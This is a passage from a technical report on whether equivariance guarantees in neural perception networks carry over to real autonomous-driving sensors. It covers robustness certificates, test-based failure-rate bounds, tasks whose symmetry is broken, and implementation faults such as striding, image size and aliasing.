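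In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained small prediction networks on a limited range of orientations and tested them on the others. In 3D, the error of an ordinary network trained without rotated copies was about 17 times larger at its worst unseen orientation than in the trained range, although this network was larger than the equivariant one and fitted the trained range at least as well. The equivariant network's error stayed constant across orientations, but it was about 0.43 on a scale where 1 is the error of predicting no change at all. Wang treats this constancy as a check that the code implements the mathematics correctly, since the theorem already guarantees it. The comparison with the ordinary network is more informative, although it comes from small experiments in a single-author preprint.

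Two detectors with the same failure rate can also fail in different patterns. Suppose an ordinary detector misses every car at 12 of the 360 whole-degree headings, while an equivariant detector misses one car in 30 but misses that car at every heading. Averaged over all headings, both miss 3.3 percent of cars. When the vehicle drives round a bend, the ordinary detector loses each car briefly and then detects it again. The equivariant detector keeps missing the same car, and only a change other than rotation can help, such as denser laser points at a shorter distance. A system that relies on later frames to correct earlier mistakes therefore loses some protection with the equivariant detector.

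But engineers can also find and repair such a failure more easily. They can reproduce it at any heading, and if retraining corrects the failure at one heading, it does so at all of them, because the retrained network is still equivariant.

### From exact copies to noisy ones

The orbit argument covers only exact rotated or translated copies of a tested scan. A real sensor never produces one, because measurement noise in each laser return moves the new scan slightly off the orbit, even after a pure rotation. To cover these scans too, Schuchardt and colleagues combine equivariance with adversarial robustness, the property that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output.

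They first redefine what counts as a small change. A turn of 30 degrees moves a laser point at 20 metres by more than 10 metres, so the two scans are far apart by any ordinary distance d, although they show the same scene. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore align the scans before comparing them:

d̂(x, x′) = min over g in G of d(x, g·x′).

This is called the action-induced distance. It is zero for a pure rotation. If noise then moves each of 100 points by 2 centimetres, the distance is at most 0.2 metres, because the squared displacements add up to 100 × 0.02² = 0.04, and the square root of 0.04 is 0.2.

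This definition gives the largest distance that is the same for all transformed copies of x′ and never exceeds d. If γ is any function with these two properties, then γ(x, x′) = γ(x, g·x′) ≤ d(x, g·x′) for every g, so γ cannot exceed the minimum over g. The minimum itself has both properties.

Outputs need different treatment. If we simply compared f(x) with f(g·x′), even a perfect detector would appear unstable, because its boxes are supposed to turn. Aligning the outputs as closely as possible would be too lenient, since a detector that turned its boxes by some arbitrary angle would then get a perfect score. Schuchardt and colleagues instead undo exactly the transformation that acted on the input. They call a prediction f(x) equivariant-robust, for an input tolerance ε and an output tolerance δ, if

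d_out(f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x′)) ≤ δ

for every g in G and every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. If G contains only the identity, this is ordinary adversarial robustness. If ε is zero, it is a limit on the equivariance error at x.

Checking this condition directly would mean searching over all perturbations and all transformations at once. Their Proposition 2 removes the transformations from the search: for an equivariant network, a prediction is equivariant-robust exactly when it is robust in the ordinary sense, with the same ε and δ. The proof takes one line:

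g⁻¹·f(g·x′) = g⁻¹·g·f(x′) = f(x′).

The transformation g cancels, and what remains is the ordinary condition d_out(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ.

Suppose an engineer has proved that perturbations of up to 0.2 metres in one scan move the reported centre of the car by at most 0.3 metres. If the detector is equivariant, the same limits hold for every rotated copy of the scan. The perturbation can come before or after the rotation, because rotation does not change its size. If the original reported centre was 0.5 metres from the true centre, the centre reported for any rotated and perturbed scan is at most 0.8 metres from the true centre of the rotated car. However, an attacker who finds a small perturbation that hides the car at one heading can also hide it at every other heading by rotating the perturbation.

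*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) had earlier proved the corresponding result for invariant classifiers. If such a classifier gives the same label to every input in a region, it also gives that label to every input on an orbit that passes through the region. For translations, one can therefore subtract the average displacement of all points before measuring the perturbation, so shifting the entire cloud by one metre counts as no perturbation. The 2022 result did not address whether the label should be constant across the larger region, which is why the 2023 definition starts from the symmetry of the task.

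Proposition 2 extends an ordinary robustness proof but does not supply one. Schuchardt and colleagues note that many equivariant architectures have no specialised proof method, so engineers must use statistical methods such as randomised smoothing.

### What 1,000 failure-free scenes establish

For most scenes, an engineer has test results and no proof. Suppose a detector passes on 1,000 scenes drawn independently from the conditions of use. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^1000. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

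p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3 percent.

When an exactly equivariant detector is run on each scan at eight headings, the seven additional runs only repeat the first result, so they test the software and add no evidence about the failure rate. Because the eight results for one scene are not independent, counting 8,000 passes would wrongly lower the bound to 0.037 percent. Suppose the detector cannot recognise a certain type of trailer at any heading, and that this trailer appears in 0.2 percent of scenes. The chance that none of the 1,000 scenes contains it is about 13.5 percent, and in all of those cases the engineer would claim a failure rate below 0.037 percent when the true rate is at least 0.2 percent. A valid 95 percent bound may be wrong in at most 5 percent of cases.

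Equivariance can extend the 0.3 percent bound on the failure rate to any distribution of headings, as long as the distribution of scenes stays the same. The following derivation is original to this report. Each scan can be described by a scene c in a standard orientation and the heading θ at which the sensor sees it. In general, whether the detector fails depends on both. If the three premises of the orbit argument hold and the score determines pass or fail, failure depends only on c. The failure rate is then the probability of drawing a scene on which the detector fails, whatever the distribution of headings. The same bound applies to the share of scenes that fail at their worst heading.

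| Detector and test, with no failures observed | Runs | Conclusion at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one heading per scene | 1,000 | At most 0.3 percent of cases fail under the tested distribution of headings |
| Ordinary, the same eight headings for every scene | 8,000 | At most 0.3 percent of scenes fail at any of the eight headings; no conclusion about those in between |
| Exactly equivariant, one heading per scene | 1,000 | At most 0.3 percent of scenes fail at any heading |

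Suppose the test vehicle drove mostly on a north–south road, and its network received the scans in a map frame, where north always points the same way. An ordinary detector might fail on every scan from an east–west road, and the test could easily miss this. An equivariant detector cannot fail just because the road runs in a different direction. But if the east–west road leads through a town with cyclists and tram stops, the distribution of scenes has changed too, and the bound no longer applies to either detector.

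The derivation also depends on the size of the group. If the network is equivariant only to quarter turns, the test result at 10 degrees carries over to 100, 190 and 280 degrees but not to 30 degrees. The 1,000 scenes must also be independent. A thousand consecutive scans from a single drive would not be, because they show largely the same cars.

In a closely related result, Beck and Ochs prove that an equivariant network's expected error on an equivariant task equals its expected error on one representative per orbit. They do not require all orientations to be equally common, which suits driving, where most cars are aligned with the road. Their theorem also covers translations, which many earlier results exclude.

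Wang's *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) gives the closest published parallel to the test-count argument. Wang estimates how many steps a prediction network's error stays below a limit, and calibrates the estimate on held-out data so that the probability of it being too optimistic is at most a chosen value. If the network and the dynamics are equivariant, a calibration on one range of orientations holds for the whole orbit at the same confidence, because the estimate is too optimistic either everywhere on an orbit or nowhere. He found no overoptimistic estimates in 50 audits, so the formula above gives an upper bound of 5.8 percent on their rate. He used the 50 audits as the sample size, rather than the 86 finer checks within them, because checks within one audit are not independent.

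Wang's experiments show that the practical benefit depends on the task. In a 3D manipulation task, the equivariant network's estimates were never too optimistic after calibration on one range of orientations. One ordinary network's estimates were too optimistic in 40 percent of cases after calibration on one range, 21 percent after two and 11 percent after four. A second ordinary network's estimates were never too optimistic, but they were so cautious that they were less useful. In a 2D task inside a circular arena, ordinary networks did as well as the equivariant one. Wang limits the 3D claim to rotations about the vertical axis, because gravity breaks the other rotational symmetries of the dynamics.

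### How much training data the symmetry saves

The bounds so far apply to a network that has already been trained. Generalisation theory studies how well a network trained on a limited sample will do on new data from the same source, and therefore how much training data it needs. Researchers long assumed that built-in symmetry reduces the amount of data needed, but according to *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021), earlier arguments were often heuristic and none had proved that the benefit is greater than zero.

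Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculate the saving for kernel ridge regression, a classical method that predicts from similarities to the training examples. With n training examples, the part of the expected error that more data could remove shrinks in proportion to

(σ² · vol(M/G) / n)^(s/(s + d/2)).

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, and s measures the smoothness of the true function. M/G is the space in which each orbit counts as a single point, and it has volume vol(M/G) and dimension d. A finite group divides the volume by the number of transformations, so four rotations have the same effect as four times as much data. A continuous group can also lower d. With s = 3, for example, reducing this error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data when d is 3, but only about 22 times when d is 2. Tahmasebi and Jegelka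 also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

Their result assumes an exactly invariant target, and it applies to neural networks only when they behave like kernel methods. The reduction in dimension may also be tiny for raw sensor data. A cloud of 20,000 points has 60,000 coordinates, and rotation about one axis removes only one dimension. The gain would be substantial only if the scans varied in far fewer ways than their coordinates allow.

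How a network obtains its symmetry can also affect the saving. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) compares error bounds based on the covering number, which is the number of small balls needed to cover all possible inputs. For an invariant network, the balls only have to cover the space of orbits. For an ordinary network, they have to cover the full input space, which takes at most n times as many balls for a finite group with n members. Canonicalised networks lie between the two, and can lose the entire advantage on some sets of inputs if the rule that chooses the standard pose is discontinuous. These are upper bounds on the error, so they do not prove that a particular canonicalised network will do worse.

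Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested the predicted saving on an artificial task with 1 to 12 rotations. In theory, doubling the number of rotations should halve the data the invariant network needs relative to an ordinary one, a rate of 1. Adly estimated 1.28, but the more cautious of his two 95 percent intervals runs from −0.63 to 1.72, so the data are also compatible with no saving. His clearest finding was that a network built for the wrong rotations needed more data than one with no built-in symmetry.

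Training on rotated copies can achieve much of the same reduction in training data. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) reports that an ordinary transformer trained on transformed copies became as data-efficient as an equivariant one after thousands of passes through the data. In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025), the equivariant network for predicting molecular properties improved faster as the dataset grew, but the network trained on rotated copies was sometimes more accurate when data were scarce. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that the advantage of equivariant networks in predicting atomic forces grew with scale. These results come from different tasks and training budgets, so a developer cannot use them to determine how many LiDAR scans a detector needs.

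Generalisation theory can also bound the error of a specific trained model, but the bounds are loose. Beck and Ochs calculated such bounds for classifiers with random variation in their weights. For rotated handwritten digits, their equivariant model had an error rate of 21.9 percent and a bound of 50.5 percent. For the CIFAR-100 photographs, the bound was 133 percent, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. The symmetry tightened the bounds in all eight experiments, by 10 to 34 percent. Even so, a safety engineer who needs a failure rate below 1 percent would learn far more from the 1,000 independent test scenes.

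## Does the perception task have the symmetry that the network imposes?

The orbit argument assumes that the task is equivariant, meaning that the correct output y(x) transforms along with the input x. Whether this is true depends on the world and what the designers want to know about it. The assumption often holds for some inputs and fails for others, a case that Wang, Zhu and colleagues analyse.

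### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Write p(x) for the probability density with which the input x occurs in use. For an input x that does occur and a transformation g, the symmetry of an equivariant network is

- correct if g·x also occurs and its correct output is g·y(x);
- incorrect if g·x also occurs but its correct output is something else;
- extrinsic if g·x never occurs, so that p(g·x) = 0.

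Digits show all three cases under a half turn. A 0 stays a 0, a 6 becomes a 9, and an upside-down 4 is not a digit that people write.

Because the definitions involve p, which case applies can change with the ODD. Suppose a network treats a street and its mirror image alike. If it runs only in France, mirrored streets hardly ever occur, so the symmetry is extrinsic. If the developer extends the ODD to Britain, mirrored streets become common, and the symmetry becomes correct or incorrect depending on the task.

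### The error that an invariant classifier cannot avoid

An invariant classifier gives every input on an orbit the same label. If the correct labels differ, it must get some of them wrong, and it does best by choosing the label that is correct for the most probable share of the orbit. Wang, Zhu and colleagues define the orbit's total dissent as the probability of the remaining inputs, which this label gets wrong. They prove that the error rate of any invariant classifier is at least the total dissent added up over all orbits.

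Their example has four possible inputs. Two of them form one orbit, have different correct labels and occur with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. The other two form a second orbit and share a label. An invariant classifier must give both inputs in an orbit the same label. It can always be right on the second orbit, but on the first it does best by choosing the label of the more common input and getting the other wrong. It therefore errs at least 30 percent of the time, however much data it trains on, while an unconstrained classifier could be right every time.

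The bound predicts real results fairly well. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections to classify printed digits. Such a network has to get either the 6s or the 9s wrong, so the theory predicts at least 10 percent error. The network reached 92.5 percent accuracy, slightly above the predicted maximum of 90 percent, probably because a turned 9 differs from a 6 in some fonts. It recognised only 63 percent of the 6s and 76 percent of the 9s, compared with about 95 and 96 percent for an ordinary network. American airports paint a single 6 on some runways and a single 9 on others, so an aircraft should not read them with a rotation-invariant classifier.

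Calculating the bound requires knowing p, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues name this requirement as the main limitation of their theory. Nobody knows p for whole street scenes, but for a narrow question, such as which of two signs a camera has found, counting the signs along the intended routes would give a usable estimate.

### Symmetries that produce impossible inputs

Extrinsic equivariance doesn't force any errors, because the network's answers on impossible inputs don't matter, and it can even improve performance. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict, from two pictures of three toy ducks, by which multiple of 45 degrees the ducks had turned. When the camera looked down at a slant, rotating a picture produced a view that the camera never takes, instead of a picture of rotated ducks.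 A network with built-in invariance to picture rotation still beat an ordinary one, especially with little training data. Training the ordinary network on rotated pictures closed most of the gap.

Imposing a symmetry can also prevent a network from using the easiest cue. In one experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace were slightly different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred. An ordinary network could learn left and right, and it succeeded in 99.5 percent of trials. A network with built-in mirror symmetry had to learn the shades instead, and it succeeded in 71.5 percent.

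We therefore need experiments to find out whether an extrinsic symmetry helps or harms. Either way, it adds nothing to a safety argument, because the equivariance proof relates a real input only to inputs that the system will never receive.

### Mirrored signs and mirrored traffic

Mirroring a traffic sign often changes its meaning. The dataset paper *CURE-TSR* (2017) reports that training on mirrored copies lowered sign-recognition accuracy by more than 6.5 percent, partly because a mirrored "no parking" sign resembles "no stopping". *Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset and Data Augmentation* (2023) warns that flipping and rotating both confuse left-turn signs with right-turn signs.

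Rotation alone can turn one sign into another with a different meaning. The European "keep left" sign is a blue disc with a white arrow pointing diagonally down to the left. A quarter turn anticlockwise makes the arrow point down to the right, which means "keep right". If 60 percent of these signs in the ODD say "keep right" and 40 percent say "keep left", a classifier of cropped signs that is invariant to quarter turns will misread at least 40 percent of them. If the network instead sees the whole street, the turned image also shows a road running up the side, so the symmetry is extrinsic.

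Sometimes a better choice of group action solves the problem. To get more training examples of rare road markings, the dataset paper *CeyMo* (2021) mirrored images of arrows and gave each copy the label of the mirrored arrow. The reflection then acts on the labels by swapping "left arrow" and "right arrow", and equivariance under this action is correct. *CeyMo* did not mirror images with bus-lane, cycle-lane or "slow" markings, because these lose their meaning when mirrored and no swap of labels would be right for them.

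Reflection equivariance is usually harmless for predicting 3D boxes, because a mirrored car is still a car and its box is the mirrored box. But it prevents a path planner from choosing a side of the road when the scene looks the same in a mirror. On a straight, empty road without markings, for example, the planner's path must equal its own mirror image, so it has to run down the middle. *Breaking the Symmetry* (Balachandar, Poulenard and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for 3D shapes, where equivariant networks cannot divide a left-right symmetric object into its left and right halves. The paper solves this by adding a layer that is sensitive to mirror orientation but keeps the equivariance to rotation.

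Reflection turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, but rotation about the vertical axis does not, so equivariance under SO(2) or SE(2) does not require a network to treat the two as equivalent. Experience with steering networks suggests that mirrored American roads are a poor substitute for Australian ones. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, trained a network on mirrored American images and tested it on Australian highways. Its mean squared steering error was 930, the highest of the four training methods tested. After further training on Australian images, the error fell to 3.5, the lowest of the four.

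Mehraban and colleagues blame mirrored signs and other asymmetric features for the poor result. This is only a conjecture, because a network trained on the unmirrored images also tended to steer the wrong way, and the American and Australian recordings differed in more than driving side. The same caution applies to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026). Its driving policy, trained on data from Boston, reached its goal in 42 percent of simulated Singapore scenarios, and in over 90 percent after practice on the Singapore map. The two cities differ in road layout as well as in which side of the road people drive on.

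### Gravity and upright pedestrians

Gravity singles out one direction in space. *Learning Physical Dynamics with Subequivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2022) shows that this reduces a physical system's symmetry from all rotations and reflections to those that leave the vertical unchanged.

This matters when a detector is invariant under all of SO(3). Suppose a classifier receives isolated clusters of LiDAR points, each from one person, and has to separate people who are standing from people lying on the road. If a lying person looks like a standing one turned by 90 degrees, both are on the same orbit. If 2 percent of the people are lying down, the most accurate invariant classifier labels everyone as standing. It is right 98 percent of the time and misses every person on the ground. (This is an illustration with invented numbers.)

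*Learning Physical Dynamics with Subequivariant Graph Neural Networks* addresses this by giving the network the direction of gravity as an additional input. *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (2023) explains why this works by distinguishing passive from active symmetries. A passive symmetry is a change of coordinates, which turns every vector, including gravity, but changes nothing physical. An active symmetry moves the objects themselves while gravity stays fixed, so the only rotations and reflections that qualify are those that leave the vertical direction unchanged.

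When a drone's sensor pitches by 20 degrees, the points and the gravity vector rotate together in the sensor's coordinates. A network that is SO(3)-equivariant in both inputs therefore keeps its guarantee at every attitude and can still distinguish a standing person from one lying down. But the guarantee also depends on the instrument that measures gravity. If that instrument is off by 3 degrees, the network's input is no longer an exact rotated copy of the original.

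### Position in the image as a cue to distance

On flat ground, how low an object appears in the image indicates its distance from the camera. For a level camera at height Y with focal length f in pixels, a car whose point of contact with the road appears y pixels below the image centre is at distance fY/y. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested whether the MonoDepth network relies on this cue by pasting cars into street images. The estimated distance changed almost as it should when they changed only a car's vertical position, but did not change at all when they changed only its size.

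A convolutional layer that is equivariant to shifts gives the same output for the same patch wherever it appears. With a focal length f of 720 pixels and a camera height Y of 1.65 metres, a tyre edge 60 pixels below the image centre is 19.8 metres away, and one 80 pixels below is about 14.9 metres away. If both patches look alike and the network sees nothing else, it must give the same distance for both. For numerical outputs, Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove that an invariant network's mean squared error is at least the variance of the true answer over each orbit, averaged over the orbits. If the two distances are equally common, the best single answer by this measure is about 17.3 metres, which is wrong by about 2.5 metres each time.

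If the horizon is also in view, a network can measure the gap between horizon and tyre, which stays the same when the whole image shifts. Shift equivariance is then harmless and may even be desirable, because a small camera pitch roughly shifts the whole image without changing the distance to the car. MonoDepth is not shift equivariant in this way. When van Dijk and de Croon cropped images higher or lower to imitate pitch, the horizon in its depth map moved by only about 71 percent of the true shift.

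Changing the camera's height moves nearby objects further in the image than distant ones. The image does not shift as a whole, so proofs of shift equivariance do not cover this change. In simulations in *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025), raising the camera by 0.76 metres reduced one detector's average precision from 76 to 41 out of 100. Giving the detector the true depths restored the score to 76, so wrong distances caused nearly all of the loss.

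### The output has to be able to turn

Many image detectors report an axis-aligned box, the smallest upright rectangle around an object. Seen from above, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide that points along the x-axis has a box of 4.5 by 1.8 metres. After the car turns by 30 degrees, its box measures about 4.8 by 3.8 metres. Turning the original box by 30 degrees gives a tilted rectangle, which this format cannot express.

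*Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection* (Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues, 2021) explains why no rule can compute the new box from the old one alone. A square with sides of length d and a circle of diameter d have the same box. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the circle's box is unchanged, but the square's box has sides of about 1.41d. A detector that is equivariant to this rotation and gives both objects the correct box beforehand must give both the same box afterwards, so at least one of those boxes is wrong.

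Many programs that rotate training images rotate the corners of the old box and draw a new upright box around them. This rule isn't a group action, because rotating back doesn't restore the original box. Rotating the car's 4.8 by 3.8 metre box by −30 degrees this way gives a box of about 6.1 by 5.7 metres instead of 4.5 by 1.8. Kalra and colleagues found that training on such oversized boxes often made detectors worse than training without rotation.

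Quarter turns are an exception because they only swap a box's width and height. A detector with axis-aligned boxes can therefore be equivariant to p4 but not to SO(2). Boxes with a heading angle allow equivariance to any rotation about the vertical axis. They cannot represent the pitch of a car on a ramp, so a drone detector needs boxes with three angles to be equivariant to SO(3).

### When an attacker moves the points

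Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, argue that equivariance itself makes LiDAR detectors vulnerable. These networks compute features of an object that do not depend on its position. If an attacker falsifies the data to move a real car's points, the features stay the same and the detector reports a car at the false position. Certified defences that run the network on many subsets of the points do not help, because the car is displaced in every subset. A camera may not expose the deception either, because it measures distance poorly.

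Even a detector that is accurate everywhere and has no built-in symmetry would have to report a car at 40 metres if it received the data that a real car there would produce. Otherwise it would miss real cars at that distance. The attack therefore works against any accurate detector if the false data are realistic, so the main fault lies in trusting the data, not in equivariance.

Equivariance does contribute to the problem when the false data are unrealistic. A car at 40 metres returns only about a quarter as many laser points as the same car at 20 metres. A cluster with far too many points for its distance is therefore suspicious, but features that ignore position cannot reveal the mismatch. Such a scan would not occur naturally, so this is a harmful case of extrinsic equivariance. An ordinary network could learn to notice the mismatch, though normal training does not ensure that it will.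 A separate check of point density against distance would help both detectors.

Hallyburton and Pajic propose similar checks. Their system describes how objects are arranged, for example which vehicle is in front of which, and compares the descriptions from camera and LiDAR. They call it early work, and the one scene they report in detail is simulated, so it is not yet clear how often the check would raise false alarms in traffic.

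### Relaxing the symmetry, and what it costs

When a symmetry is partly wrong, the simplest repair is to impose a smaller group. Dropping reflections or tilts removes many of the problems above and keeps the proof exact for the remaining transformations. This doesn't help if the symmetry holds for one input but fails for another under the same rotation. Researchers have therefore built networks that can depart from their symmetry. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* surveys several methods, including adding a small unconstrained pathway alongside an equivariant one.

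How much the unconstrained pathway weakens the guarantee depends on whether anything limits its departure from equivariance. Suppose the software caps the distance the pathway can move a reported box centre at 0.1 metres. The pathway can then contribute up to 0.1 metres to f(g·x) and another 0.1 metres to g·f(x), so the equivariance error is at most 0.2 metres. A test showing an error of at most 0.3 metres at one heading is therefore enough to meet a requirement of 0.5 metres at every heading. If training only discourages large departures, there is no fixed limit from which to calculate this margin.

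*R2Det* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an object detector, has no such limit in its design. It starts from group convolution but adds learned numbers to the matrices that rotate its filters. Small initial perturbations improved accuracy and large ones reduced it. Once the filters are no longer exact rotated copies of one another, the equivariance proof for group convolution no longer applies. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) goes further by having training determine how far each layer departs from the symmetry. The designer can therefore measure the remaining symmetry only after training, and has to measure it again after every update.

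Other papers on relaxed symmetry acknowledge this limitation. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) notes that the deployed model is no longer equivariant if the symmetry breaking persists after training. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) tests its network's symmetry on a stated set of transformations and states that this is not exact certification.

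A network can also depart from equivariance only on certain inputs. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, study robots that learn by trial and error. In their example, a robot can rotate its planned movement with the scene unless an obstacle that has not rotated is in the way. A learned switch selects an equivariant network where the symmetry holds and an unconstrained one elsewhere. To train the switch, the researchers compare an equivariant and an unconstrained predictor of what will happen next, and treat unusually large disagreement as a sign that the symmetry has failed.

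Chang and colleagues prove that if the switch is right everywhere, the symmetry introduces no error into the estimated value of the robot's actions. If the switch wrongly applies the symmetry somewhere, the error is at most the largest one-step mistake divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the weight the robot gives to each further step into the future. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100 times the largest one-step mistake.

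For a perception network with such a switch, f(g·x) = g·f(x) is guaranteed only if the switch selects the equivariant branch for both x and g·x. A learned switch might select different branches for the two, even where the task is perfectly symmetric. An engineer could prevent this by making the switch invariant, but then it could not distinguish a "keep left" sign from its quarter-turned copy and would have to send both to the unconstrained branch, where only ordinary testing applies.

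## Why does equivariance proved on paper fail in the running network?

Most image networks contain several steps that keep only every second value, and such a step is not equivariant to shifts. For the signal 1, 0, 1, 0, keeping the first and third values gives 1, 1. If the signal first shifts by one place, with the last value moving to the front, it becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, and the same step gives 0, 0, which is not a shift of 1, 1.

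The proofs for convolutions assume an infinite grid, exact arithmetic and layers that all respect the symmetry. A running network violates all three assumptions. Engineers can eliminate some of the resulting errors but only reduce others. Cropping, resizing and sensor effects add further errors before the data reach the network.

### Striding and pooling

A layer with stride 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time instead of one, which leaves a quarter as many values for the next layer to process. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) point out in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* that a total stride of s preserves equivariance only for shifts by multiples of s in both directions, which is one in s² of all whole-pixel shifts. A network that halves its resolution five times has a total stride of 32, so it preserves equivariance for only one shift in 1,024.

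The underlying problem is aliasing. The alternation 1, 0, 1, 0 is the finest pattern a grid can hold. A grid with half as many points cannot represent it, so the pattern shows up as a constant whose value depends on where the sampling started. The usual remedy is to blur the signal before downsampling. Averaging each value with its neighbour turns both 1, 0, 1, 0 and its shifted version 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, so keeping every second value gives 0.5, 0.5 in either case. The shift then no longer affects the output, but the blur has also removed the pattern.

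Subsampling causes smaller errors when the image is smooth. For example, Mouton and colleagues use a signal with the values 2, 2, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, and sampling every second value gives 2, 3, 1, 2 both before and after a one-pixel shift. We should therefore expect the largest errors for fine detail, such as lettering or a pedestrian only a few pixels wide.

### One pixel of image size

Striding can also break equivariance to rotation, depending on the size of the image. Suppose a pooling layer with a 2×2 window and stride 2 processes a 5×5-pixel image. It starts at the top left and has no room for a third window, so it ignores the rightmost column and the bottom row. After a quarter turn of the image, the layer still ignores the right and bottom edges, but these now show different parts of the scene.

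Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, prove that a layer is exactly equivariant to quarter turns only if no pixels are left over:

(i − k) mod s = 0,

where i is the width of the square input, k the width of the filter and s the stride. They trained a small rotation-invariant network to tell an image from its quarter-turned copy, which should be impossible. With images 32 pixels wide and a filter of width 3, the network told them apart perfectly. With images 33 pixels wide, the same architecture could not.

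The condition has to hold in every layer. In ResNet-18, a widely used image network, the usual 224-pixel image violates it in the first layer, while a 225-pixel image satisfies it throughout. This fix takes almost no extra computation, but it covers only rotations of the whole image. Shifting the image by one pixel still changes which values the strides keep. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) notes that Cohen and Welling's own p4 networks have this problem because they use ordinary pooling with stride 2.

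Training can increase a network's equivariance error. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a p4 version of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at 224 pixels. The equivariance error in its last stage rose during training and ended higher than with random weights, even though nothing in the task required the network to distinguish rotations. They found that a network also learned to break its symmetry on microscope images of tissue, whose orientation is arbitrary. A small equivariance error measured on one set of weights may therefore not stay small after retraining, whereas a proof that holds for all weights still applies.

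An approximately equivariant network loses accuracy on orientations missing from the training data. When the test images were turned by multiples of 90 degrees, the exactly equivariant network classified 72.6 percent of ImageNet correctly, the approximately equivariant one 60.0 percent and an ordinary one 48.1 percent. The exact network had the same score on upright images, as the orbit argument implies. The approximate network matched that score on upright images, and did better than the exact one on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 94.8 against 93.4 percent. A developer who tests only on upright images therefore has no reason to notice the fault, and may even prefer the approximate network.

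### Detectors under one-pixel shifts

Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, measured what such faults do to complete object detectors. They placed each validation image of COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, in a black frame at four positions that differed by at most one pixel. They cropped nothing, so an equivariant detector would have reported the same boxes, moved with the image. For each image, they then chose the position that most helped or most hurt the overall score. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and here counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

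| Detector | Original position | Worst positions | Best positions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

These gaps are about as large as the differences between the detectors, so a one-pixel shift could change their ranking. In one image, a detector labeled the same animal a cow or an elephant depending on the shift.

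The true gaps may be larger. Average precision ranks the detections from all images together, so finding the exact extremes would mean trying 2^10,000 combinations of positions. Manfredi and Wang instead optimized the positions one image at a time. Every score they report comes from an actual choice of positions, so the true best is at least as high as their best, and the true worst is at least as low as their worst.

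Blurring before each downsampling step reduced the gap between Faster R-CNN's best and worst scores from 6.4 to 4.6. The paper reports that the gap for RetinaNet fell to 3.4, but the best and worst scores it lists are 7.2 apart, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. Raising CenterNet's output resolution to match its input hardly helped. CenterNet was the least stable of the three detectors, even though it was the only one trained with extensive augmentation, including random crops.

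A detector for text in photographs showed a similar pattern in *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (Glitzner, Neudeck and Härtinger, 2022). Under shifts of up to 16 pixels, the gap between its best and worst scores was 12.9 percentage points on one dataset and 21.7 on another. Replacing strided convolutions with average pooling removed most of the dependence on position in a toy experiment with a single white cross, but only reduced the gap on the harder text dataset from 21.7 to 17.6 points. These detectors are old, and newer ones may do better or worse, but the experiments show that small errors inside a backbone can affect the reported boxes.

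### Nonlinearities and half-pixel shifts

Applying ReLU to each pixel commutes with whole-pixel shifts, which only move values to other pixels, but it generally doesn't commute with shifts of a fraction of a pixel. Suppose a smooth wave has the sample values 0, 1, 0, −1. ReLU gives 0, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25. If the wave moves by half a pixel, the samples become 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, and ReLU gives 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.35. The output of a final layer that averages over the image would therefore change, even though the wave has only moved.

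The cause is again aliasing. ReLU cuts the wave off at zero and leaves sharp corners, which contain detail too fine for the grid. An alias-free activation doubles the resolution by interpolation, applies the function there, filters out the fine detail and returns to the original grid. In the example, the mean is then 0.30 before and after the half-pixel shift. A quarter-pixel shift still changes it to 0.33, so some error remains. Replacing ReLU with a polynomial can remove the error completely. Squaring a signal, for example, at most doubles its highest frequency, so a sufficiently fine temporary grid captures all the frequencies that squaring creates.

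### Borders and interpolation

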